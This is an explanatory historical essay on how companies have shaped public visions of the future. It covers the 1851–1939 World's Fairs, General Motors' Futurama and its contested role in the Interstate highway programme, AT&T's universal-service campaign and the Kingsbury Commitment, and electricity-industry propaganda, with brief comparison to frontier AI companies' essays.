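# How companies have shaped public visions of the technological future, from the World's Fairs to AI developers

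## Why companies exhibit the future

A corporate vision is a public picture of the future in which a company gives its own technology a central part. Examples include a carmaker's display of a country full of express highways and an AI chief executive's description of how the company's models could help cure diseases. Companies have spread these visions through advertisements, films, speeches and essays. In the 1930s their grandest medium was the world's fair, a public exhibition, open for some months, where nations and companies show their products and abilities. For most of their early history, fairs had displayed goods rather than visions of the future.

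### From rows of goods to imagined societies

The first world's fair, the Great Exhibition, opened in London's Hyde Park in May 1851 and drew over six million visitors in five and a half months. According to the V&A, the London museum that grew out of it, 13,937 exhibitors lent more than 100,000 objects, which the organisers sorted into raw materials, machinery, manufactures and fine art. A royal commission ran the event, and juries awarded medals, giving the highest to about 170 exhibitors. The organisers hoped that the British public would learn to recognise good design. Manufacturers sent their actual products, which were shown beside those of their competitors.

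These fairs were also good places to find customers. According to *The Story of the Exposition* (Todd, 1921), the official history of the 1915 fair in San Francisco, an inventor took a small booth there to sell an egg timer. Hospitals, shoemakers and railwaymen also wanted it, and he had 41,000 orders within a few months.

A busier attraction at the same fair was the Ford Motor Company's working assembly plant. Every afternoon except Sunday, hundreds of people stood at the guard rail to watch a bare chassis move along at 15 inches a minute, gain its wheels, engine, windshield and a little gasoline, and drive out into the courtyard. Todd reports that the plant produced a car every ten minutes for three hours, or 18 a day, and 4,338 over the season. Schiavo (2010), in *The Line of Least Resistance*, an essay on fair design for the National Building Museum in Washington, puts the output as high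 as 25 a day, but Todd's numbers are consistent with one another and are probably more reliable.

Ford was still exhibiting a present-day product, cars that distributors had reserved weeks in advance. But it now also showed how it made them, and other firms at San Francisco went further and showed how they treated their workers, with films and models of washrooms, playgrounds and employees' clubs. Todd attributed this to a growing spirit of service in business, but he was writing for the company that ran the fair and had reason to think well of its exhibitors.

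The organisers of Chicago's 1933–34 fair, "A Century of Progress", dropped the old competitions in themed halls and let companies build their own pavilions (Ganz, *Fan Dancing and Fan Belts*). This change was partly accidental, because the organisers had wanted firms to exhibit cooperatively. Ganz argues in *Cooperative Progress at the 1933 Chicago World's Fair* that the failure of those plans gave big business the chance to manage its own surroundings and image. Visitors could see a ninety-foot panorama of the electricity supply, from generation to use, and a Westinghouse robot that talked and smoked. General Motors continued the tradition of factory displays by assembling 25 cars a day in front of visitors.

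By 1939 the largest exhibits presented whole societies. The slogan of the New York World's Fair was "Building the World of Tomorrow". In its theme exhibit, Democracity, visitors stood on a rotating platform and looked down for six minutes on a model of a planned metropolis, with sound and lighting effects. The most popular exhibit was General Motors' Futurama, a ride above a model of the America of 1960. The telephone and the electric light had debuted at earlier fairs as inventions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Technology as Hope* (2005), the fairs of the 1930s let companies present their technologies as part of a more prosperous future. Again, the older style of exhibit continued alongside the new one. Ford spent more than $5 million on its New York exhibit, and The Henry Ford's photograph note *Crowds near Motor Assembly, Ford Exposition, New York World's Fair, 1939* mentions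 manufacturing demonstrations there.

When companies moved from exhibiting goods to exhibiting futures, they changed what visitors could check. Visitors in 1939 could not check a depiction of 1960 the way visitors in 1915 could count the cars from the guard rail.

### Why the change came in the Depression

After the stock market crashed in October 1929 and mass unemployment followed, many people blamed corporate capitalism. In Ganz's account, large American companies came to the Chicago world's fair to win back the respect and credibility that their leaders had lost. They spent $20 million as exhibitors in 1933 and another $12 million in 1934. The organisers badly needed the money because they had chosen to run the first world's fair without a government subsidy. Five more American fairs followed that decade. Humanities' *Enchanting Reality* (2011) describes the federal government as an enthusiastic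 collaborator in the decade's fairs, and adds that fear of social upheaval may have motivated the businessmen on their committees.

Robert Lund, president of the National Association of Manufacturers, stated the motive more bluntly outside the fairs. In a confidential memorandum of September 1933, he wrote that "the public does not understand industry" and blamed industry for never having told its story. *The National Association of Manufacturers and Public Relations during the New Deal* (Tedlow, 1976) traces the campaign that followed. The association's spending on public relations rose from $36,500 in 1934 to $793,043 in 1937, by then more than half of its income. Most of the money went into fighting trade unions and President Roosevelt's economic programme through radio serials, billboards and newspaper advertisements. Some businessmen thought the campaign did more harm than good, and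 AT&T stayed out of it. The campaign is good evidence of what worried manufacturers in those years, though less so of why any one of them built a pavilion.

Companies were already shaping their public image before the Depression. Coal-mine operators hired a publicity man, Ivy Lee, in 1906. *The Corporation Nobody Knew* (Marchand, 2011) describes how Alfred Sloan, on becoming president of General Motors, found the corporation little known beyond Wall Street and turned to the advertising man Bruce Barton to give it a public character. The Depression made such efforts more urgent. According to a book chapter by Schiavo, quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Corporate Modernism* (2012), modern design might have been a "marketing ploy" before 1929 but became "an urgent response to crisis".

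Besides the political reason, companies have a simpler commercial one for exhibiting the future. A family with no money to spare in 1933 was unlikely to buy a new car after seeing an exhibit, but it could still come to believe that cars and the companies that made them belonged in any good future.

To build that belief, companies turned to industrial designers, a new profession whose members had often come from stage design, advertising or shop display. The best known were Norman Bel Geddes, Walter Dorwin Teague, Henry Dreyfuss and Raymond Loewy. They advised clients against oversized sales booths because, as Schiavo sums up their thinking, "selling the big idea was more valuable than selling goods". Teague wanted to drop technical details unfamiliar to the public and spoke of leading visitors "craftily through a planned maze". Robertson's *Cultural Hegemony Goes to the Fair* takes this phrase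 from the historian Jeffrey Meikle.

The designers whom companies hired to persuade the public also had convictions of their own. Bel Geddes talked of designing "social structure" as well as household objects, and Teague believed that industrial design was the only hope of making a mechanised world fit to live in. A single exhibit could therefore reflect both a designer's sincere hopes and a client's commercial interest, and visitors could not easily distinguish the two.

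### Forecast, goal, advocacy and advertising

It helps to ask what kind of statement a corporate vision is. It may be a forecast (what will happen), a goal (what the company will try to do), advocacy (what other people should do) or advertising. An invented carmaker of 1939 could have produced one of each:

- Forecast: "By 1960 most American families will own a car."
- Goal: "We will build a car that most families can afford."
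- Advocacy: "The government should build express highways."
- Advertising: "See the new models at your dealer's today."

The forecast, the goal, the advocacy and the advertisement are easy to judge when they are kept separate. The forecast can be checked against what later happens, and the company's own spending and effort show whether it was serious about the goal. The advocacy is sound if the highways are worth their cost to the people who pay for them. The advertisement works if it leads people to visit the dealer.

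Companies' visions of the future usually serve several purposes at once. For example, the sentence "By 1960 you will cross the country on express highways, in a car like ours" is phrased as a forecast. It also encourages the government to build the highways, since the forecast can only come true if it does. The sentence announces what the company means to sell, and it may well make the reader want a car.

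General Motors' brochure for visitors to the Futurama blurs the kinds in this way. It offered to show "what can be done" and what the country "may well be like one day", then described the part highway development could play in "a finer and richer America". Miller's *Futurama* (2020), which quotes the brochure, calls the exhibit propaganda for the car industry and government, though "not necessarily a lie". Words like "can" and "may well" committed General Motors to very little, so the company would not have been wrong if the highways had never been built.

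E. L. Doctorow's novel *World's Fair* has a sharper reading. The narrator's father comes out of the Futurama and remarks, in a line that Robertson quotes, that "we must build them the highways so they can sell us the cars". The father has heard the advocacy and the advertising inside the forecast. (He also enjoys the ride.)

When a company blurs forecast and advocacy, it can say that a failed forecast was only ever a goal, and it can answer objections to its advocacy by saying that it is merely describing what is coming. Similarly, the sentence "AI will do most scientific research within ten years" might be an estimate, a research plan, a case for public money or a pitch to investors, and it is impossible to tell which from the wording alone. But an estimate made with mixed motives can still be right, so a listener who treats it only as a sales pitch can miss a true forecast.

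### Some terms, and the companies in question

Legitimacy is the public's acceptance that a company's power and way of doing business are proper. A company can have legitimacy without being popular, since people may grumble about their electricity bills and still accept that one company should run all the wires in town. Early in the twentieth century, large corporations lacked legitimacy more than they lacked sales. According to its description on the textbook site Slugbooks, Marchand's book *Creating the Corporate Soul* follows AT&T, U.S. Steel and others as they tried to reassure consumers and politicians that their size did not threaten democracy.

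The scholars Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a widely shared picture of a desirable society reached through technology, which institutions keep alive. The American suburb, with its detached house, garage and drive to work, is an example. Road departments, mortgage lenders, zoning boards and films all sustain that picture, and no single company owns it. A corporate vision, by contrast, belongs to its company until other people adopt it. Miller calls the Futurama itself an imaginary, but the exhibit alone cannot show how widely Americans came to share its picture.

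Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public. For example, a city might set up a board to keep taxis safe. If the established taxi firms come to dominate the board, and it then refuses new licences to keep fares high, they have captured it. Asking for rules is not capture in itself, because some rules that suit a company also suit the public.

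Transformative AI means AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could do most office and laboratory work for less than a human wage would very likely qualify.

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general AI models, have the most to say about transformative AI. The main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with its laboratory Google DeepMind. Meta and Microsoft also develop general models. Firms that only build products on other companies' models are not frontier AI companies. Leaders of the frontier companies have written essays about the future for the general public. These essays are the nearest present-day counterpart to the pavilions of 1939.

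### Three questions for the evidence

Nearly 45 million people went to the New York fair, but attendance does not show whether the visions persuaded them. Some historians have written as if visitors simply absorbed what the designers intended. Robertson objects that people take what they like from such a show and ignore or mock the rest. The objection is reasonable, but the main evidence for it is Doctorow's novel, which cannot establish what real visitors thought. Evidence of persuasion has to come from the audience, ideally from both before and after they saw the vision.

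Company exhibits may have changed policy. The historian Robert Rydell told MIT Technology Review that enthusiasm for the Futurama helped push the federal government to build a national highway system. To show this, a historian would need evidence that the exhibit influenced the officials who made the decisions, and some idea of what those officials would have done without it. Engineers, motorists and state governments also had views on roads and could have influenced them too.

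The National Building Museum's exhibition on the 1930s fairs told visitors that "their tomorrows look much like our today". Humanities agrees only in part, because the private car and the single-family home did spread but brought sprawl, pollution and traffic with them. Miller thinks the Futurama's accuracy matters less than the ideal it presented. That may be true for a historian of car culture, but people deciding how far to believe the next company's forecast need to know how the earlier ones turned out. They also need to know why, because a company that persuades a government to build the future it predicted will look like a good forecaster whether or not it had any foresight.

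## General Motors' Futurama and the American highway programme

The Futurama is the most famous example of a company that supposedly changed public policy by exhibiting the future. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors showed visitors a model of America in 1960 with express highways running all over it, and in 1956 Congress funded a national network of them. President Roosevelt and his engineers had started planning such a network well before the Fair opened, though the sequence of events has often led people to credit the exhibit.

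### The ride

General Motors called its pavilion Highways and Horizons. It was a curving, windowless hall in glossy grey, usually with a long queue outside. Visitors shuffled along a winding ramp into a dark, blue-lit lobby under a gigantic map of the United States. According to Places Journal's *Highways and Horizons*, the map presented the country as a system of highways rather than of states.

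At the end of the ramp, visitors sat in upholstered, high-backed chairs on a moving belt. Rejeski, in *Who Needs Futurists When You Have The World's Fair*, gives the belt's length as 1,600 feet and its speed as 102 feet a minute. That makes the ride just under 16 minutes long, the figure the designer, Norman Bel Geddes, also used. Other accounts give 15 or 18 minutes. Each chair had its own loudspeaker, and a 20-ton sound system played 150 recorded messages, timed so that visitors heard about each scene as they passed it. The narrator, an actor from the Mercury Theatre, spoke softly, as if to one person.

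The model lay below the chairs and covered 35,000 square feet. The Museum of the City of New York's *I have seen the future* records that craftspeople built it in 408 sections. It had half a million buildings, over a million trees of 18 kinds and 50,000 cars, about 10,000 of which moved. The belt climbed over a mountain range and circled down towards a city, and the model-makers varied the scale of the cars so that visitors felt they were flying. Chemical vapour made the clouds, and coloured lights took the landscape through a day and night. Bel Geddes had learned these techniques in the theatre, where, as Miller describes, he had built sets that put the audience inside the scene.

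In *Magic Motorways*, published the following year, Bel Geddes explains that his staff reproduced stretches of Wyoming, Pennsylvania, Missouri and other states in the landscape, and projected real cities such as St. Louis and Omaha twenty years ahead. The "express Motorways" of 1960 ran through the whole model, with seven lanes in each direction and set speeds of 50, 75 and 100 miles an hour. Experts in control towers would tell drivers by radio when they could change lanes. The model contained no people and, in its first season, no churches. After complaints, Bel Geddes added 200 places of worship for 1940.

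The quarter-hour ride ended above a model of a street junction in the city of 1960. Visitors then left their chairs and walked into a full-size version of the same junction, where pedestrians were kept apart from traffic. General Motors displayed its products on three of the four corners, one of which was a showroom where visitors could inspect its 1939 cars. They went home with a badge that read "I Have Seen the Future".

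### What it cost and how many people rode it

Bel Geddes first budgeted $2 million, but the final cost was $7 million, which Miller converts to $131 million in 2019 money. The spending shows how much General Motors wanted the audience. It is weaker evidence that anyone at the company believed in the fourteen-lane roads, since a showroom at the end of a popular ride might have been worth the money anyway.

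Shell Oil used Bel Geddes's vision of the future before General Motors did. He built a model city for the company's 1936–37 advertising campaign, which promoted a gasoline for the stop-and-go driving that motorists would face until the city of tomorrow arrived. He then offered the Futurama to Goodyear, the tyre maker, which turned it down. All three companies could use the same vision because each would gain if Americans drove more.

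Published attendance figures differ by a factor of five, but three of them are consistent. Rejeski gives 28,000 visitors a day, and Miller 30,000. The Federal Highway Administration's *FHWA By Day*, a chronicle of the agency's history, puts the total for the 1939 season at over five million. The season ran for 185 days, from 30 April to the end of October, and 28,000 visitors a day over that period comes to about 5.2 million.

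The belt held 552 people and took just under 16 minutes to go round, so it could move about 2,100 people an hour. To carry 28,000 in a day it had to run full for more than 13 hours, so it could hardly have carried many more.

A much larger figure, 27 million, also circulates, for example in TheBlaze's *the early american car and the vision for the future*. At 30,000 riders a day it would have taken 900 days to reach that total, and the Fair was open for only about 350 days over its two seasons. If the 1940 season had gone as well as the first, the two together would have produced about ten million rides. The 27 million may be a garbled count of admissions to the Fair as a whole. (The same article has General Motors commissioning the exhibit in 1927, so it probably isn't the best guide.)

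Bel Geddes was a showman, so his own numbers also need checking. He wrote that between 5,000 and 15,000 people stood in line at any time and waited more than an hour, but a line of 15,000 would have meant a wait of seven hours. When the machinery broke down on 13 October, 3,000 people were waiting. A line of that length meant a wait of about an hour and a half, which seems more typical.

Futurama gave five million rides in one season, an extraordinary number in a country of about 130 million people without television. Rejeski says that almost 5 percent of Americans saw the exhibit within a year, but the true share was below 4 percent, and lower still if many people rode twice.

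### What General Motors wanted from government

General Motors could build cars but not a national road network, and its cars were worth more to people with good roads to drive on. Places Journal interprets the exhibit much as the father in Doctorow's novel does: the federal government would build the roads, and General Motors would supply the cars and the way of life that went with them.

Bel Geddes admitted that the ride's narration did not explain how any of the changes would come about, and he blamed a shortage of time. William Knudsen, the president of General Motors, said only that the exhibit would show what travel on the superhighways of the future "may conceivably be like". The commercial stake was clearer in an estimate that Rejeski quotes. About two years before the Fair, Miller McClintock, who directed street traffic research at Harvard, calculated that Americans, who then owned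 roughly 30 million cars, would buy another 5 to 10 million if they had an efficient street system.

Bel Geddes made his full case for better roads in *Magic Motorways*, where he argued that cars had improved much faster than roads. A modern car could do 85 miles an hour, but American traffic averaged 20. Congestion cost New York City a million dollars a day, and accidents killed 32,400 people a year across the country. He blamed the age of the routes, some of which had started as bison trails, and wrote that automobiles were "in no way responsible for our traffic problem".

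Norman Bel Geddes's diagnosis of the traffic problem suited carmakers very well. It was one-sided but reasonable, because roads laid out for horses were causing jams and collisions. He proposed a national system of motorways with no level crossings, separate lanes for each speed and automatic control of the cars, so that people could drive from San Francisco to New York in 24 hours. He wrote of a "Federal obligation" to develop the country's transport, and expected the roads to repay their cost by encouraging more driving.

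Some of Bel Geddes's other ideas were less obviously useful to General Motors. The University of Texas at Austin's archive note *Job 384, Magic Motorways Book, 1938-1956* lists small cars for city driving, suburban subway lines and car parks for commuters. He also wanted motorways to stay out of cities and connect to them by feeder roads. The same archive holds his book contract, dated August 1938, nearly nine months before the Fair opened. His plan suited General Motors, but he seems to have developed it out of his own enthusiasm rather than at the company's request.

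### The road lobby

General Motors also lobbied for better roads. From the 1920s, carmakers, truckers, oil companies, farmers' organisations and estate agents pressed for highway spending, often with the support of highway engineers. One of their main organisations was the National Highway Users Conference, which Alfred Sloan of General Motors founded in 1932. It campaigned for governments to spend gasoline tax revenue only on roads, and for a system of trunk highways between the states.

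Bel Geddes thanked the Conference in his book. He also thanked the Automobile Manufacturers Association, the American Road Builders Association and the federal Public Roads Administration, and said that he had made "liberal use" of their knowledge and ideas. This matters for any claim about his influence on highway policy, because some of the thinking in his work had come from the industry and the officials he is supposed to have inspired.

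Officials and industry also met outside the World's Fair. At a meeting elsewhere in New York on 17 October 1939, while the Futurama was still running, the federal engineer Herbert Fairbank explained the government's own plans to the chairmen and secretaries of the state petroleum industries committees. His talk survives in *A Highway Program for the United States* (Fairbank 1939).

The publicity continued after the war. In 1953 General Motors held a national essay contest on how to plan and pay for better highways, and gave the first prize of $25,000 to Robert Moses, the builder of New York parkways and bridges. Burgess's *futurama, autogeddon* describes a Conference publication that pictured the proposed Interstate system as Lady Liberty, with consumer goods pouring from her cornucopia. In 1956 the trade magazine *Automotive Industries* ran a special report called "The New America That's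 Coming". According to the University of Texas at Austin, the report repeated many of Bel Geddes's ideas, some word for word and without credit.

By then people from the industry held positions close to President Eisenhower. Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, had left the company in 1953 to become Secretary of Defense. In 1954 Eisenhower asked Lucius Clay, a retired general who sat on the General Motors board, to head a committee on a national highway programme. The other members came from the construction firm Bechtel, Bankers' Trust, the machinery maker Allis-Chalmers and the Teamsters union, and all five men had much to gain from road building.

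The Clay plan proposed to borrow $25 billion through bonds. Congress refused and adjourned in the summer of 1955 without passing a highway law, so membership of committees was not enough to settle policy. Weingroff (2006), in *Essential to the National Interest*, reports that the highway interests who supported the Interstates agreed only that they did not want to pay for them.

The interests then compromised. The Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1956 authorised $25 billion over 13 years for a 41,000-mile network, with the federal government paying 90 percent of the cost. The act put revenue from taxes on fuel and other products bought by road users into a Highway Trust Fund. General Motors therefore got the roads it wanted at public expense, and the people who bought its cars paid much of that expense through these taxes.

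Miller credits the 1956 Act to decades of lobbying by the car industry and its allies, together with local champions of urban expressways such as Moses, and gives no credit to Bel Geddes's theatrical gifts. Miller is probably right about Bel Geddes but may give the lobby too much credit. Weingroff found that nobody in the congressional debates of 1955 and 1956 opposed the Interstates as such, which suggests that the idea had plenty of support outside the industry. The lobby's reluctance to accept higher taxes also helped to delay the programme by a year.

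### Did the Futurama lead to the Interstates?

In the common account, as told by the polling company Gallup, the Futurama was so popular that President Roosevelt asked Bel Geddes to advise the nation on transport, and this work led to the Federal-Aid Highway Act of 1944. The Act required federal and state officials to choose the routes of a 40,000-mile "National System of Interstate Highways".

Roosevelt, however, was interested in superhighways long before Futurama opened. In *A Moment in Time*, Weingroff, the federal highway agency's historian, describes a memorandum of 9 December 1934 in which the president dictated the routes of a transcontinental toll network. Mertz, who wrote a history of the Interstate's origins, reprints a Washington Post report of February 1935 on Roosevelt's enthusiasm for the plan and the jobs it would create. He also counts at least a dozen superhighway bills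 and resolutions in Congress between 1936 and early 1938.

On 2 February 1938 Roosevelt gave Thomas MacDonald, the chief of the Bureau of Public Roads, a map on which he had drawn three routes across the country and five from north to south. He asked whether tolls could pay for them. MacDonald sent his answer in April. Congress heard about this private study and in June ordered a public one, on up to three superhighways across the country and up to three from north to south. Hitler's Germany was presenting its new motorways to the world as a vision of the future, and Time magazine thought that the legislators were looking at them with admiration.

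Roosevelt sent the public study, *Toll Roads and Free Roads*, to Congress on 27 April 1939, three days before the Fair opened. In the study, according to Weingroff's *Designating the Urban Interstates*, Fairbank used traffic surveys from 46 states to test a 14,336-mile toll network that would cost $2.9 billion. He found that most trips were short and most car-owning families had modest incomes, so many drivers would stay on nearby free roads and the tolls would not repay the bonds.

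Congress had asked only about superhighways and tolls, but Fairbank and MacDonald added a master plan for a free network of 26,700 miles. It included express routes into the centres of large cities, belt roads around them, and bypasses that drivers could enter only at a few points. According to a history published by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the administration used the toll study to put forward this broader proposal. The Bureau of Public Roads (1939) reported that Roosevelt had recommended the study to Congress as a basis for action. The government therefore had a national plan, backed by the president, before Futurama opened.

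The Shell advertisements had put Bel Geddes's ideas into circulation before the Futurama, but they appeared in 1936 and 1937, after Roosevelt dictated his routes in 1934. The general idea of cross-country highways was much older. Mertz mentions William Randolph Hearst's call for transcontinental highways in 1906 and a 1913 map that joined the state capitals with 18,000 miles of road, sixteen feet wide, to be paid for by tobacco smokers.

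The consultation Gallup describes may have taken place, but Gallup cites no letter or minute. Roosevelt liked drawing roads on maps and already agreed with the advice, so the consultation would be weak evidence of influence even if it happened. The documented origins of the 1944 Act lie in a committee that Roosevelt appointed in April 1941, whose seven members did not include Bel Geddes. Its report, *Interregional Highways*, went to Congress in 1944 and led directly to the Act's clause on the Interstate system.

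### What the road builders thought

Federal engineers did not look to Bel Geddes for guidance. Business Week reported in September 1939 that the Bureau was "inclined to pooh-pooh the plan", but that some people thought the Bureau could do with a few new ideas. Moses toured the exhibit and, in Rejeski's account, called it "all very beautiful" but impractical, and told people to think of the bond issue it would require. He accepted prize money from General Motors fourteen years later.

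Bel Geddes returned the engineers' disdain. In *A Vast System of Interconnected Highways*, Weingroff quotes his criticism that the federal master plan and its rivals in Congress linked city to city in "an arbitrary grid" and would only relieve existing traffic jams. He wanted planners to work out where Americans would live in fifty years and build for that.

The engineers had a different model, the Pennsylvania Turnpike, which was already under construction. It opened on 1 October 1940 with 160 miles of divided road, two lanes each way, a ten-foot median, gentle curves and no level crossings. Weingroff argues that it settled what a superhighway would be. The Futurama's roads seemed to be more than the country could yet afford, but Pennsylvania had built the Turnpike within a current budget, with a federal grant of $29 million towards the $71.5 million cost. The Interstates had neither the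 Futurama's control towers nor its hundred-mile-an-hour lanes. The standards that federal and state officials agreed in 1956 specified divided roads, usually with four or more lanes, and design speeds of 50 to 70 miles an hour.

The resemblance between Bel Geddes's map and the finished Interstates is poor evidence of his influence, because anyone who set out to join the main American cities by direct roads would have drawn many of the same lines. The two plans differed most over whether the motorways should enter the cities, and on that question the government followed its engineers rather than Bel Geddes.

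The engineers did, however, underestimate demand for the Pittsburgh-to-Carlisle route. Using traffic data for 1937, MacDonald and Fairbank had estimated that it would attract 715 vehicles a day as a toll road. The turnpike on that route carried about 565,000 vehicles in its first three months, or more than 6,000 a day. The comparison is rough, because traffic had grown since 1937, the road was a novelty, and some drivers used only part of it, but these factors are unlikely to explain an eightfold gap. Bel Geddes had argued that good motorways would encourage driving and so create much of their own traffic. On this point he was nearer the truth than the officials, even though his client was a carmaker and they had nothing to sell.

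### Causing, speeding and popularising

The Futurama did not cause the federal highway programme in any ordinary sense, because Roosevelt's interest, the congressional order and the master plan all came before it. Weingroff and Mertz both wrote for the federal highway agency and may be inclined to give its engineers the central role, but the evidence for this sequence comes from dated laws, a map in the National Archives and newspaper reports from before the Fair.

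It is harder to say whether the exhibit made the programme come sooner. Invention & Technology's *The Rise Of The Interstates* reports that the Senate considered and rejected an $8 billion network of toll highways in 1938. If five million rides had changed the politics, a bill, an appropriation or some other sign of it should have appeared in 1939 or 1940. Financial History (2021) reports that Congress took no action on the master plan before preparations for war distracted it. The 1944 Act chose a mileage but did not start a programme to fund and build it, and Congress took another twelve years to provide one. This evidence is not conclusive, because the war might have interrupted a movement that was gaining strength. But nobody has produced evidence of such a movement in Congress, and the money came 17 years after the exhibit, so it seems doubtful that the exhibit sped up the programme.

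The claim that the Futurama made express highways more popular is the most plausible of the three. The Federal Highway Administration credits the exhibit with helping to create public support for the interregional highways that became the Interstates. The agency had no obvious reason to flatter General Motors, whose plan its own engineers had mocked, but its chronicle includes no measurements of that support. The ride gave millions of people a clear picture of a kind of road few had driven on, which a 1939 report full of traffic counts was unlikely to do.

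Many people already liked the idea of superhighways, which makes the exhibit's effect hard to judge. Mertz concludes from the press of the time that by 1938 superhighways were popular with the newspapers, the president, Congress "and perhaps the public". Bel Geddes himself wrote that the nation was sympathetic to a national system, citing the federal report and the bills in Congress as evidence. In May 1939 Gallup asked fairgoers which exhibits they found most interesting, not whether they would pay for the roads, so his poll cannot separate the exhibit's effect from that existing enthusiasm.

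## Forecasts by telephone, electricity and nuclear companies

Telephone, electricity and nuclear companies had more at stake with government than General Motors, which wanted roads. Governments could decide whether these companies faced competitors, who could own them and how much they owed after an accident. All three industries described an attractive future to the public while those decisions were still open.

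### One telephone system

Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents began to expire in 1893, and competitors quickly entered the market. Pai (2013), in *Remarks of FCC Commissioner Ajit Pai at TechFreedom's Forum*, counts 80 competitors in 1894 and over 3,000 less than ten years later. The market share of AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone companies, fell from 95 percent in 1894 to 49 percent in 1907. Its return on investment dropped from 46 percent to 8 percent.

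The Bell companies and their rivals, known as independents, generally refused to connect their lines to each other. In a town with both systems, a shopkeeper who wanted to receive calls from every customer with a telephone had to pay for two telephones, and business groups in New York, Chicago and New Orleans objected. The independents replied that two telephones were still a bargain. According to *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997), a business in Indianapolis paid $72 a year in 1898 to reach 2,286 subscribers. After a rival company opened, a business could reach 21,000 by paying the two companies a total of $94.

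Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907 and introduced the slogan "One System, One Policy, Universal Service" in that year's annual report. AT&T sent its annual reports to shareholders and to thousands of newspapers and opinion leaders. In 1908 it also began a national magazine campaign with the advertising agency N. W. Ayer. According to *AT&T* (1977), an article in the Journal of Advertising, Vail hoped to win over a public that resented the company's treatment of its competitors. In an advertisement from a series that began in 1912, AT&T said that "the whole nation is within speaking distance" for anyone with a Bell telephone. AT&T was still years away from linking every community, so this was really a forecast, though written in the present tense.

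People now usually take "universal service" to mean an affordable telephone in every home, with some customers subsidising others. Mueller argues that this meaning came much later, and that Vail meant every telephone user should be able to call every other user, on one network under one management. Mueller's main evidence is the debate in 1907. Nobody disputed that telephones were spreading fast, and the independents charged less than Bell and had done more to reach places without service. A promise of telephones for everyone would therefore have been a poor argument against competition. Vail came closest to making that promise in 1910, when he said that "some sort of a connection" should be within the reach of all.

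Vail started from the sound observation that a telephone becomes more valuable as it reaches more people, which economists now call a network externality. Two unconnected systems divide the subscribers, so neither is a full substitute for the other. Vail added that only central control could keep thousands of exchanges technically compatible. Because a monopoly might overcharge, he accepted that public commissions should supervise its prices and service. He told shareholders that regulation "has come to stay", according to the newspaper report *For Public Control*. He wrote in his 1910 report, as quoted by Mises Wire, that competition and regulation "cannot be had at the same time".

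This argument is weakest where it moves from one network to one owner. Two companies can connect their lines and still compete, and many states passed laws requiring telephone companies to connect. Vail objected that small rivals would then benefit from the larger network Bell had built. His objection had some merit, and some independents opposed connection too. But Bell was helping to cause the inconvenience that its advertisements blamed on competition. Mueller thinks the company deliberately withheld connection from its competitors until it had won support for a regulated monopoly.

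### The Kingsbury Commitment

By 1913 AT&T was fighting lawsuits in almost every state over its prices or its purchases of competitors. The Department of Justice had brought an antitrust case, and its petition, *United States of America v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, named Vail as a defendant. The Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, was working with congressmen on a bill to nationalise the long-distance lines.

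On 19 December 1913, Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, wrote to the Justice Department promising that the company would sell its shares in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independent companies connect to its long-distance lines. In a letter of the same day, *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (Wilson, 1913), President Wilson welcomed AT&T's offer to "adjust the business to the conditions of competition".

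The promise to connect had almost no effect. An independent company had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay an extra ten cents per call. Its subscribers could call Bell's but not receive calls from them. The offer also excluded exchanges within fifty miles of each other, and about 95 percent of calls went no further than that. Mueller found no evidence that any sizeable independent accepted the offer.

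The promise to stop buying competitors had more effect, though perhaps less than the purchase figures suggest. According to History of Computer Communications, AT&T bought 135,924 telephones with the companies it acquired in 1912 and only 19,187 in 1913. Kingsbury wrote his letter twelve days before the end of 1913, so the letter cannot explain that fall. AT&T had been postponing purchases since Vail wrote a letter in August 1912. The commitment may have helped to keep the number of telephones acquired below 35,000 a year until 1916, but it rose to 131,853 in 1917.

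By then the Justice Department was letting Bell and the independents exchange territories, so that each became the only telephone company in its own area. In 1921 the Willis-Graham Act allowed mergers with official approval, and over the next 13 years federal regulators approved 271 of 274 acquisitions.

Pai, then a member of the Federal Communications Commission, calls the Kingsbury Commitment a case of regulatory capture in arguing against similar agreements for wireless and internet telephony. He is right that federal officials approved exchanges of territory that ended local competition, but Mueller found that city councils and voters, including those in state referenda, usually supported a single system. Even Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in Buffalo and was one of the ablest defenders of competition, observed in 1916 that subscribers were gradually moving to whichever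 system was larger.

Vail's advertising gave people a good argument for a single system, but it is hard to say how much it contributed to this change of mind, because they had other reasons to want one. Mueller judges that the public was almost evenly divided in 1907, but there were no polls. Bills to allow telephone mergers or prevent competition failed in Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio in 1909 and 1910, when the advertising campaign was already running. Support for a single system grew later, after subscribers had lived with two systems for years and state commissions had come to prefer regulation to competition. The war also pushed the industry towards central control. Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance* notes that the Post Office ran the whole telephone system for a year from August 1918.

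### The electricity companies' publicity

Private electricity companies worried instead that governments would go into the power business themselves. Their trade body, the National Electric Light Association, represented more than 500 companies that produced over 90 percent of the country's electricity. DeSmog (2023), an environmental news site, takes these figures from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who count the industry's effort in the 1920s among the largest propaganda campaigns.

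The companies described an attractive future in which electricity did the heavy work in homes, factories and farms. They were right that electricity would spread. But a city's own power station could run the same lamps and washing machines, so the forecast did not show that private companies should supply the power. The association needed separate arguments for private supply, which it took into schools and colleges.

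In 1928 the Senate ordered the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices unfair business practices, to investigate the industry. Time's *Power Probe* reported that the investigators began with the industry's propaganda in schools, colleges and the press, then turned to its finances. A separate volume, the commission's *Public utilities. Utility corporations, report to Senate* (1936), covered "publicity and propaganda activities by utilities groups and companies". The companies had wanted to improve their reputation, but the inquiry damaged it. Time described the industry as the "prime bad boy" of American business in the eyes of the public, Congress and the commission.

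Congress then passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935, despite bitter opposition from the industry. A holding company owns shares in other companies. Some electricity holding companies owned other holding companies, forming several layers above the firms that ran the power stations. They operated across state lines, which made them hard for any one state to regulate. According to Encyclopedia.pub, the act confined each holding company to a single state and broke up those with more than two layers.

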